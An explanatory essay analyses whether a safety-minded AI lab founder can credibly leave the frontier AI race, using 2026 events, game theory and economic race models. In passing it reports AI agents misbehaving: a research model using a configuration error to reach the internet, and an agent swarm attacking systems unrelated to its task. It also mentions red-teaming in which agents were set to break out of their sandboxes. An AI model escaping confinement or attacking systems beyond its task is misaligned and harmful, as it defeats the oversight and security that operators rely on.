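# Can a Safety-Motivated Founder Credibly Leave an AI Race They Criticize?

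## What leaving the race means and when it is believable

Frontier labs are companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, compete to train each new generation first, a competition usually called the AI race. Some of their founders and executives say publicly that the race is dangerous, perhaps to everyone alive, while their own companies lead it. An obvious retort is that they could leave. Whether they could do so credibly depends a good deal on what "leave" means.

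Early September 2026 provides an example. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The following Tuesday, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over the race. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, sided with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the same day that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubted the warnings, writing that technology companies have long said one thing and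 paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes Coxon's choice using the economist Albert Hirschman's contrast between "exit" from a failing institution and "voice" inside it. Those two terms may cover a researcher's options, but a founder has more, because they may be able to change what the company does as well as where they work.

### Five acts that people call leaving

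A founder who resigns takes one person's work and judgement out of a company. The models, chips and other staff remain, and investors still have the same reasons to want the next model. A resignation is also easy to undo, since the founder can join or start another lab within weeks. In March 2024 Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan left Inflection AI, a company they had co-founded to rival OpenAI, and went to Microsoft. Fortune (2024) noted that Microsoft's announcement called the move an "organizational update" and mentioned only "several members" of the team besides the two founders. Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in *Microsoft-backed Inflection Arranges Unusual Payout for Startup's Investors* that Microsoft had hired most of the staff and would also sell Inflection's models through its cloud service. Both founders were still in the industry after leaving their company. Leaving the race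 means ending one's own work on more capable frontier AI, with no plan to resume.

Closing the company removes more from the race. The team breaks up, and its planned training runs do not happen. But the staff can take jobs with competitors, and the data centres are just as useful to another tenant. In May 2026 SpaceX, which has an AI business of its own, agreed to provide Anthropic with all the capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre, over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Three months earlier Elon Musk had been calling Anthropic "evil", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Both companies were still operating when they made that deal; the creditors of a closed lab would have even less reason to leave its chips idle. Much also depends on whether the owners delete the trained models or sell them. Of the five acts, closure is the hardest for the founder to reverse, because they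 would have to raise money and hire people again for a new company.

A company can also stay open and end its frontier work. Character.AI, which makes chatbots for entertainment, did this after Google licensed its technology and hired away a fifth of its staff, including its co-founders. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, explained that training frontier models "got insanely expensive", as quoted by Capital Brief. By the time Tech Brew (2025) interviewed Inflection's chief executive, Sean White, in March 2025, that company had also said that it was no longer focused on next-generation frontier models. This kind of exit removes a competitor from the race but keeps the business running, so the company could in principle return. Each year away makes a return harder, however, because the leading researchers have left and the cost of training is rising.

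A pause delays a lab's work. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic then became the second leading lab to reveal a temporary pause in some of its advanced training. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. A lab can end a pause whenever it decides to, and outsiders may hear of it late. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*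 (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and issued its statement about the restart on 23 October.

Slowing down, or pacing, means continuing to work on more capable models, but at a slower rate that is meant to let safety research keep up. Some of what this takes can be measured. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to run. The slowdown itself is much harder to observe, because nobody outside the company knows how fast it would otherwise have gone. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that, on the day Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI also said in a post that its researchers now got 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own. A lab could slow its largest training runs and still speed up overall. It could also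 drop the slower pace without telling anyone.

### The promise, the permanence and the motive

People who argue over whether to believe a founder often have different claims in mind: a promise to leave later, under some condition or on some date; a claim that an exit already made will last; or a claim that the founder left, or will leave, out of concern for safety. Any of these claims is credible when people believe it for good reason, either because the founder will still want to act as stated when the time comes or because the founder will be unable to do otherwise.

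Suppose a founder announces in March that the company will end its frontier work in December, when its computing contract expires, and suppose no supplier is willing to renew it. Observers should believe the promise, but they learn nothing from it about the founder's concern for safety, and the exit may not last if a new supplier turns up the following spring. Character.AI's departure looks fairly durable for the reason Perella gave, which had nothing to do with safety. By contrast, one can fully accept OpenAI's stated reason for its September pause and still expect training to resume, as it did.

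A rival deciding whether it can safely stop cares whether the first lab will stay stopped, and the founder's motive hardly matters to it. But a legislator deciding whether to treat the founder's departure as evidence of danger cares mostly about the motive. Umoh observes that the longer someone has taken part in a system they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from "retrospective absolution".

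### Two labs and one table

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help analyze when a rival would believe a promise to stop. In the example below, two labs, A and B, each choose to stop or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better, and their sizes are only illustrative.

| | B stops | B races |
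|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, *t* |
| **A races** | *t*, 0 | 2, 2 |

The temptation, *t*, is what a lab gets by racing against a lab that has stopped. Suppose *t* is 5. If B stops, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by stopping. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by stopping. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, though both would have got 4 by stopping. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither lab would gain by switching alone.

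Now let *t* be 3, perhaps because a lab that races alone fears what it will build. If B stops, A does better by stopping too, getting 4 instead of 3. If B races, A still does better by racing. There are now two equilibria in which each lab makes a definite choice: both stop, or both race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

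A's best choice now depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B stopping. Stopping gives A 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 4*p*. Racing gives 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Stopping is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so A should stop if *p* is at least 2/3. For any temptation *t* below 6, the same steps give a threshold of 2/(6 − *t*). At *t* = 5 the threshold is 2, which no probability can reach, and this is the prisoner's dilemma again. The threshold also depends on the payoff for stopping alone. If that payoff were 1 rather than 0, the threshold at *t* = 3 would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

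Bessent's argument fits only one of these games. In the prisoner's dilemma a player races whatever the other does, so "they won't pause" adds nothing to the reasons for racing. It is a reason only for someone who would stop if the other side did, and who thinks *p* is low. (It is also a convenient thing to say for someone who would race regardless.)

It is unclear which game the labs are in. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models behave in such dilemmas, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. The researchers also had a language model sort 1,612 entries from a catalogue of AI risks. It found real strategic interaction in 604 of them and matched each of those to three games on average. The sorting was designed to be inclusive, which raises that average, but some ambiguity remains. A description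 of two labs racing does not determine the size of *t*, and each lab knows its own *t* better than outsiders do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warned on 15 September that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, a forecast compatible with either game.

Even in the assurance game, a lab that secretly plans to race would like its rival to stop, since it then gets 3 instead of 2. It therefore has every reason to announce that it will stop, as does a lab that means it. Game theorists call such an announcement cheap talk. A lab can make it just as easily whether or not it is sincere, so on its own it should hardly change *p*. A commitment device makes breaking a promise impossible or penalizes it. If *t* is 5, an enforceable fine of 2 for racing against a lab that has stopped reduces *t* to 3 and turns the prisoner's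 dilemma into the assurance game.

### When the promise falls due

The table assumes both labs choose at once, but in practice one of them would go first. Suppose B promises to stop a month after A does. If *t* is 5, B will get 5 by racing and 4 by keeping its word, so it will race. A can foresee this and won't stop. If *t* is 3, B will get only 3 by racing and 4 by keeping its word, so A can safely go first.

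Game theorists call this test subgame perfection. It requires a plan to make sense at every point where somebody would have to act on it, including points that nobody expects to reach. A promise fails the test if the speaker will no longer want to keep it when the time comes. Threats can fail in the same way. For example, a lab might threaten to publish its trained models for anyone to use if its rival races. If publication would ruin both labs, the rival can expect the lab to back down.

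In the assurance game, A's visible exit can lead B to leave too, provided that B expects A to stay out. B's payoff of 4 assumes that A does not rejoin the race. If A has only paused, B has to allow for A's return, and the payoffs that made it safe for B to follow no longer hold.

A founder's promise to leave "if it becomes too dangerous" does poorly on this test. It would apply when the models are at their most powerful, which is probably also when they are most valuable and competition is strongest. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled that commitment back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did act on one of its safety promises. Its internal policy required a pause in development once a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and Fortune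 (2026) reported that the company paused after deciding that Astra did. The pause stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed other research, and GPT-6 Astra was on the market within a month of the finding. This is some evidence about promises that require little sacrifice, but very little about a promise to give up the race. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but the essay names no threshold, so an outsider could not tell when the promise applied or whether OpenAI had kept it.

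### Danger as a rate

The size of *t* depends partly on how dangerous a founder thinks racing is, and that danger accumulates over time. Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. If the hazard is a constant *h* per year, the chance of disaster within *T* years is 1 − e^(−*hT*). Hubinger's 10 per cent over a decade corresponds to a constant hazard of about 1.05 per cent a year. However, Hubinger gave the 10 per cent as a minimum, and nothing suggests that the real hazard would stay constant as the models improve.

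If a lab halves its hazard rate by working at half speed, it takes twice as long to reach the same capability and ends up with the same total risk. Slowing down helps if safety work during the extra time lowers the rate further. At Hubinger's minimum rate, a two-week pause avoids about 0.04 percentage points of risk, even if the paused lab was the only source of danger. Most of the benefit therefore has to come from what the lab fixes during the pause. During its September pause, OpenAI set AI agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

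The same figure can go into the table. Suppose that racing, by one lab or both, brings a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that strikes everyone and has a payoff of −*D*, and that the original payoffs, with *t* at 5, hold otherwise. Racing alone is then worth 4.5 − 0.1*D*. If *D* is below 5, that still exceeds the 4 from stopping together, and the founder is in a prisoner's dilemma despite sincerely believing in the 10 per cent risk. If *D* is above 5, the game becomes an assurance game, and the worse the founder thinks the disaster would be, the less confident they need to be that the rival will stop before stopping is justified. The confidence required is about 78 per cent when *D* is 10 and about 16 per cent when *D* is 100.

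If the rival is certain to race, however, stopping is never the better choice in this version of the game, no matter how large *D* is, because the disaster is just as likely with one lab racing as with two. If one lab's departure instead cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5, stopping alone would become the better choice once *D* passed 36. Two founders with the same fears could therefore disagree about leaving simply because they disagree about how much their departure would reduce the risk.

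## The argument for staying in the race

Founders who fear AI and build it anyway usually defend the choice by its consequences: the world, they argue, is safer with their lab at the frontier than without it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early statement of this defence and still one of the fullest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated it twice in the autumn of 2026. It rests on five claims:

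1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not this lab takes part.
2. A cautious lab at the frontier is less dangerous than whichever lab would take its place.
3. Research on making advanced AI safe requires the most advanced models.
4. A cautious lab that succeeds commercially pulls its rivals' standards up.
5. Leaving would forfeit these gains and achieve little in return.

Anthropic has called its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier. (The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted this passage somewhat sarcastically, given the company's military work.) In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. A founder who values those benefits has a reason to stay even if the lab makes no difference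 to the risk. But the five claims are about risk, so one can test them without deciding how much the benefits are worth.

### Would someone else build it?

"Someone else would build it" can mean that rivals would build it eventually or that they would do so at about the same time. The argument depends on the second meaning, because a delay of several years could be very valuable.

The launch of ChatGPT gives a rare chance to estimate the delay. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and held it back. In a 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations (transcribed by The Singju Post), Amodei put the delay at roughly six months and said the company had been unsure about starting a race. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, OpenAI officials had considered releasing a chat assistant in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, rumours of Anthropic's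 project reached Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. If the report's unnamed sources are right, Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race, since OpenAI had similar work under way, but the rumour that Anthropic was competing brought the launch forward by three or four months.

Rivals can take over a departing lab's chips and hire its researchers, but some of a researcher's most valuable work is showing that a neglected approach pays off. Around late 2024, according to Daily Sabah, Amodei redirected researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI succeed with them. About a year later, OpenAI moved resources into its coding product, Codex, after Anthropic's Claude Code became popular. Both companies already had the people and chips,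 but used them differently once a rival had shown what was possible. A lab that leaves before such a demonstration could therefore delay progress by more than its share of the industry's chips would suggest. The delay would probably be shorter if it left afterwards, because rivals would already know what to copy.

Even if each lab is replaceable, the labs may not be replaceable as a group. Suppose three labs are each two years from some dangerous capability. If one leaves, the other two get there a month later than they would have. If all three leave, the next developer takes seven years, a delay of five years. Each founder can truthfully say that leaving would delay the capability by only a month, but that estimate assumes the other two labs continue, so it doesn't measure the three labs' combined effect.

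So "someone else would do it" is a fair reason to expect little from one departure, but it doesn't justify opposing a joint halt. Anthropic seems to accept this. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Some critics object to the calculation itself. They hold that nobody should help build something that may kill everyone, whatever others do, just as nobody may commit one murder to stop someone else committing two. Defenders reply that the rule against murder works because nearly everyone follows it, whereas only labs with scruples would follow a rule against building dangerous AI. That is true for now, but many rules that almost everyone follows today were first followed by a few people, to their own disadvantage.

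### Would the replacement be worse?

The case for staying requires that, if a careful lab left, a less careful one would take its place. Suppose three frontier labs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fourth, more careful lab has a 1 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of the four causes a catastrophe is about 15.1 per cent. If the careful lab leaves and another careless one replaces it, this rises to 18.5 per cent. If nobody replaces it, it falls to 14.3 per cent. One lab's care does not make the other labs' models safer, so a careful lab that merely adds to the field slightly raises the total risk, unless it also changes how the others behave.

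It is hard to say how much more careful Anthropic is than its likely replacement. It did hold Claude back, and in September 2026 it committed, without waiting for rivals, to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But when Amodei announced this commitment, he also acknowledged that Anthropic had suffered milder versions of an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that staff there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as Fortune reported. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach counts the company among the most aggressive in scaling up its models. The gap between Anthropic and a typical rival may well be narrower than the gap between 1 and 5 per cent.

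### Does safety research need the newest models?

Anthropic gave several reasons in 2023 for doing safety research on the largest models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some methods of supervising AI, such as having models debate each other, work only when the models are capable enough. Convincing evidence that large models are dangerous would also have to come from large models. Paying to use another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to look inside it and retrain it.

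An experiment from April 2026 partly supports this. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The newest models can therefore do some safety research themselves, although humans chose this problem and decided how to score it. Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which is a reason to distrust findings from small ones.

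But research on frontier models does not always require building the next one. Amodei argued in September 2026 that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much, and called today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If that is right, a lab that stopped training larger models would still have plenty to study. However, it would have to keep paying for chips while customers left for newer products, and its findings would matter less as rivals' models changed. Both problems grow over time, so they are a strong argument against a permanent exit but a much weaker one against a six-month pause.

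### What rivals copied

Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for the way one company can lead its rivals to improve their practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and that detailed public analyses of risk improve outside scrutiny. He also asks people who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice.

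In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak had complained that the statement never discussed how the company's actions would affect other labs. The later essay at least describes a mechanism, but the evidence that it works is thin. Anthropic was the first lab with a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, and several rivals later published similar frameworks. Dubach points out that this does not prove Anthropic influenced them, because pressure from regulators could also explain it. For example, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its own that month, 17 months after Anthropic's. The governments may have got the idea from Anthropic, however.

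The evidence from autumn 2026 is similarly ambiguous. By November, a White House accord called for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan for slowing down. But the OpenAI incident had given every lab and government its own reason to act, and it is easy to respond favourably to a plan.

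There is better evidence that Anthropic's products sped up its rivals. OpenAI hurried the launch of ChatGPT, and in 2026 it turned to coding tools. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic's rise was the immediate trigger for the turn to coding tools, and that the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo described that rise to employees as a "wake-up call". OpenAI took two weeks to answer a rumoured chatbot, while Meta took 17 months to match a safety policy. The comparison is rough because the companies differ and OpenAI already had much of what it needed. But some gap is to be expected, because a company that ignores a rival's better product loses customers, while one that ignores a better safety policy may lose a few recruits.

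Amodei says that a leading lab has more influence on standards, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and concludes that Anthropic's record validates the strategy overall. In the 2025 talk, Amodei had described the years since the founders left OpenAI as almost a "side-by-side experiment", but the two sides of a proper experiment would not keep reacting to each other as the labs do. Nobody has measured the effects on standards and speed on the same scale, so Amodei's conclusion is the opinion of an interested party.

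### Leaving as an alarm

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in 2026 that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead, Fortune reported. Anthropic later argued that a pause by one lab would change which lab leads but would not start the wider deliberation the world needs.

The opposing view is that stopping would itself start that deliberation. Companies rarely abandon their most profitable work over a danger that no court or regulator has forced them to address. If a leading lab did so, perhaps giving up hundreds of billions of dollars in value, people who dismiss its warnings as marketing would need a new explanation. Legislators who already wanted limits would find it easier to propose them. Researchers at other labs would have to explain, at home and at work, why they were carrying on, and executives who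 had said they would stop if others did would face public questions about it. On this view, even a three-month pause might be enough to start the deliberation, and few rivals could gain much ground in that time.

Anthropic set a partial precedent in 2026 when it held back its Mythos Preview model from general release and used it in Project Glasswing, an effort to find weaknesses in important software. The head of Germany's federal office for information security responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. The precedent is only partial because Anthropic kept building models. Officials may also have been reacting more to Mythos's abilities than to the company's restraint, since the model had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks.

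If a lab stopped, whether others followed would probably depend on the evidence it could show them. If it offered only a vague statement about inadequate safeguards, people would look for other motives, such as a failing product or a plan to lock in its lead through regulation. OpenAI's board had a similar problem in November 2023, when it fired Altman without making a convincing public case and had to take him back within days. A lab would be more persuasive if it identified a specific danger, tried everything it could to fix it, and let independent testers confirm that it had failed. It could then show rivals that their models had the same fault and ask governments to make every lab stop. Anthropic took on much of this role in 2023, when it said it would gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" if safety proved essentially unsolvable. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether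 today's evidence is strong enough.

A lab can probably stop as a warning only once. If nobody follows, it loses its lead, much of its revenue and most of its ability to get people's attention. That favours waiting for better evidence, even though the models become more valuable in the meantime and the lab would give up more by stopping. Rivals have given mixed signs about whether they would follow. In June 2026, a day before Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause, OpenAI wrote that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman was friendlier to Amodei's plan in September, but that plan let everyone keep training.

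### A break-even probability

The effect of leaving depends heavily on whether rivals follow, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab's departure raises the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points because the lab loses its influence on research, standards and policy, but lowers it by 1 point because the race slows. If rivals follow, the risk falls by a further 6 points. If they follow with probability *q*, the expected change in risk is 1 − 6*q* points, so leaving lowers the risk when *q* is above about 17 per cent. Leaving adds 0.7 points of risk if *q* is 5 per cent and removes 0.8 points if *q* is 30 per cent.

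In general, if leaving adds *a* points of risk through lost influence, removes *b* by slowing the race, and removes another *c* if rivals follow, it breaks even when the probability that rivals follow is (*a* − *b*)/*c*.

| Assumption | *a* | *b* | *c* | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| The lab has more influence | 3 | 1 | 6 | 33% |
| The lab has less influence | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0% |
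| Rivals absorb all its staff and chips | 2 | 0 | 6 | 33% |
| The lab was setting the pace | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0% |
| Rivals follow only briefly | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Their following leads to a treaty | 2 | 1 | 12 | 8% |

An error of one point in either *a* or *b* moves the break-even from 17 per cent to zero or 33 per cent, and nobody can estimate either number to within a point. At a break-even of zero, any chance that rivals follow would justify leaving. The benefit if rivals follow also matters, and it is linked to *q* because rivals are more likely to join a short pause than a permanent halt.

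Multiplying *a*, *b* and *c* by ten leaves the break-even probability unchanged. A founder may therefore reach the same decision as a colleague who thinks AI is a tenth as dangerous, though the founder would see far more at stake in getting it right.

### What self-interest does to the estimates

Karpf observes that Anthropic is calling for a slower pace while winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed for that sale on 1 June 2026, three days before it published its essay on pausing. Matuschak thinks that the founders, funders and employees of such a company face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that a promise to resist them needs a much fuller explanation than Anthropic gave. Anthropic itself wrote in 2023, about its forecast of rapid progress, that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

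None of this shows that the argument for staying is wrong. Whether rivals will fill the gap doesn't depend on who owns the shares, and a critic with no money at stake could accept all five claims. Self-interest is a bigger problem where the founder's own judgement is the main evidence, as it is for the lab's private influence on rivals and governments. Suppose an unbiased observer would put both *a* and *b* at 1.5 points, which makes the break-even probability zero. A founder who overrates the lab's influence by half a point, and underrates its effect on the race by the same amount, would get the original example's values of 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*. Another half-point of error in each estimate raises the break-even probability to a third. An honest founder could make these errors by remembering the meetings where their advice changed someone's mind better than the product launches that made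 competitors work faster.

Selection has a similar effect. People who think that leaving would help tend not to start AI companies, or they quit, as Jacob Coxon did. Those who remain will mostly be people who find the case for staying convincing, even if each of them reasoned honestly. (Bias can also run the other way. An exhausted founder who wants clean hands may overrate what a dramatic departure would achieve.)

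A founder could make these estimates easier to trust by predicting in writing which safety practices rivals will adopt because of the lab, and by when. The founder could also ask people with no stake in the company to estimate its effect on the race. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely, but Anthropic itself would judge whether that condition had been met, under the same incentives.

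## What rivals do when one lab leaves

The break-even calculation needs a probability that rivals follow, which is hard to estimate from past exits. Inflection and Character.AI gave up frontier work, but neither was leading the race and neither left over safety, so their competitors had no particular reason to respond. Most of what anyone can say comes from economic models, which disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether rivals can see a lab stop and whether every lab adds to the danger or only the most advanced one does.

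### One team fewer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number *e*, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

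Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and let *Δ* be the strongest team's lead over the runner-up. To catch up, the runner-up would have to set its safety *Δ* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up gets *s* − *Δ* by winning this way and (1 − *e*)*s* by letting the leader win. These payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can be that safe (up to the maximum of 1) and still win, and a larger lead lets it be safer.

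The risk of disaster with *n* teams, averaged over all possible capabilities, is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *μ* is no greater than *e*. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, removing one of three teams lowers the risk from 75 to 67 per cent. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the formula becomes 1 − *μ*/(*en*), and the same removal lowers the risk from 67 to 50 per cent.

Removing a team can instead make the race more dangerous when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is more likely to win when there are fewer teams. With *μ* at 4 and *e* at 0.5, removing one of three teams raises the risk from 3.1 to 4.7 per cent. This happens only when *μ* is fairly high, meaning that skill matters much more than cutting corners. When *μ* is low, removing a team still makes the race safer.

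These averages also don't show how the effect depends on which team leaves. Suppose three teams know one another's capabilities, which are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and *e* is 1. The leader is ahead by 0.3, so the risk is 70 per cent. If the runner-up leaves, the lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent. If the weakest team leaves, nothing changes. If the leader leaves, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead and the risk rises to 90 per cent. But all the teams in this model care equally about safety, and the leader is careful only because it is ahead. Any other team with the same lead would be just as careful, so the example doesn't show that a lab should stay in front because it is more cautious than its rivals. If the capabilities were instead 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the leader's exit would lower the risk from 90 to 50 per cent.

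Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to study a pledge by every team to give away part of its winnings. If each team pledged half to causes it valued as much as its own profit, enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another, would fall from 1 to 0.5. With three teams and *μ* at 1, this would cut the risk by almost 22 percentage points, compared with about 8 for removing a team.

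In this model the teams choose once, at the same time. A departure just means that fewer teams take part, and no team sees another stop and then decides whether to do the same.

### Stopping where a rival can see it

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can watch each other. It begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. If both men meant it, their companies are in something like the assurance game.

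In the model, both firms advance at the same steady speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can never restart. A firm's technology therefore equals the time it has spent racing. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The frontier is the more advanced of the two technologies. While it is moving, there is a hazard of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard depends on how far the frontier has advanced. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard is zero and they keep earning from what they have built.

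Once a firm's rival has stopped, the firm can stop too and keep its current profit forever. A little more progress would raise that profit by some percentage, but with some chance of losing all of it. The firm should continue only as long as the percentage gain is greater than that chance. The discount rate doesn't affect this decision because it changes the value of the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion, so a patient firm would stop at the same point as an impatient one.

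Suppose that each year of a firm's own progress raises its profit by 10 per cent, whatever its rival does, and that the hazard after *t* years is 0.02*t* per year. In year 4 the hazard is 8 per cent a year, so progress is still worth the risk. The upper threshold is year 5, when the hazard reaches 10 per cent a year and equals the gain.

If each firm instantly sees the other stop, neither firm passes the threshold in any equilibrium. Suppose first that only one firm is still racing at year 5. Its rival's technology will never change again, so the stopping rule applies exactly, and the firm stops.

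Now suppose that both firms are still racing at year 5 and at least one plans to continue. If that firm stopped instead, its rival would see this immediately, find itself racing alone, and stop too. The firm would then keep its year-5 profit with no further danger. Continuing would leave it worse off even against a rival that stood still, because from year 5 onwards the hazard is greater than the 10 per cent gain. Against a rival that is also advancing, its profit is lower still and the danger lasts at least as long. The firm therefore prefers to stop, so a plan that takes the frontier past year 5 cannot be an equilibrium.

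This again applies the test of subgame perfection, because each firm can work out what its rival will want to do after seeing it stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms, since each can expect the others to respond in turn until the last one is alone. In general, the argument requires that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage a firm gains from its own progress. Under this condition, some equilibria end before the upper threshold, but none end before the point at which a monopolist would stop. In the worked case, the 10 per cent gain doesn't depend on the rival, so a monopolist would also stop at year 5, and both firms therefore stop at exactly that date.

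Stopping at year 5 still carries a 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22 per cent, chance of disaster. Suppose that each year of a rival's progress also costs a firm 6 per cent of its profit. When both advance together, each gains only 4 per cent a year, so they would do best to agree to stop at year 2, with a 4 per cent chance of disaster. But if one firm stops alone at year 2, the other still gains 10 per cent a year from advancing and carries on to year 5. The total risk remains 22 per cent, because it depends only on how far the most advanced firm goes. The firm that stopped loses about 16 per cent of its profit during those three years, assuming that both survive.

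If leading labs today followed the same rule and believed Hubinger's minimum figure of about 1 per cent a year, they would keep racing as long as another year of progress raised their profits by more than that.

Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as the loss of the firms' future profits, which leaves out the harm of everyone dying. A founder who thought a disaster ten times worse than that would compare the 10 per cent gain with ten times the hazard, and would be willing to stop after six months if the rival did too. A rival that cared only about its profits would continue until year 5. Whether rivals follow depends on how bad they think a disaster would be, regardless of the departing founder's own values.

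The danger might also continue after everyone has stopped, for instance because the finished systems are still in use. Stopping would then avoid only the additional hazard from further progress. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm should then race on only if its percentage gain exceeds the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. With the figures above and a discount rate of 5 per cent, that ratio is 29 per cent in year 1, so the firm should stop. By year 10 the ratio has fallen to 8 per cent and the firm should race on, because it already expects to lose its profits before long and has little left to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, and it would make a late exit less likely to persuade anyone.

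### Late news and doubtful rivals

The argument for stopping at the threshold weakens if a rival is slow to learn that a firm has stopped. Suppose a firm stops at year 5 and its rival takes six months to find out. The rival keeps racing until year 5.5, which adds about a 5 per cent chance of disaster and puts the firm that stopped further behind. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first. Racing for ever then becomes one possible equilibrium, in which disaster is certain eventually.

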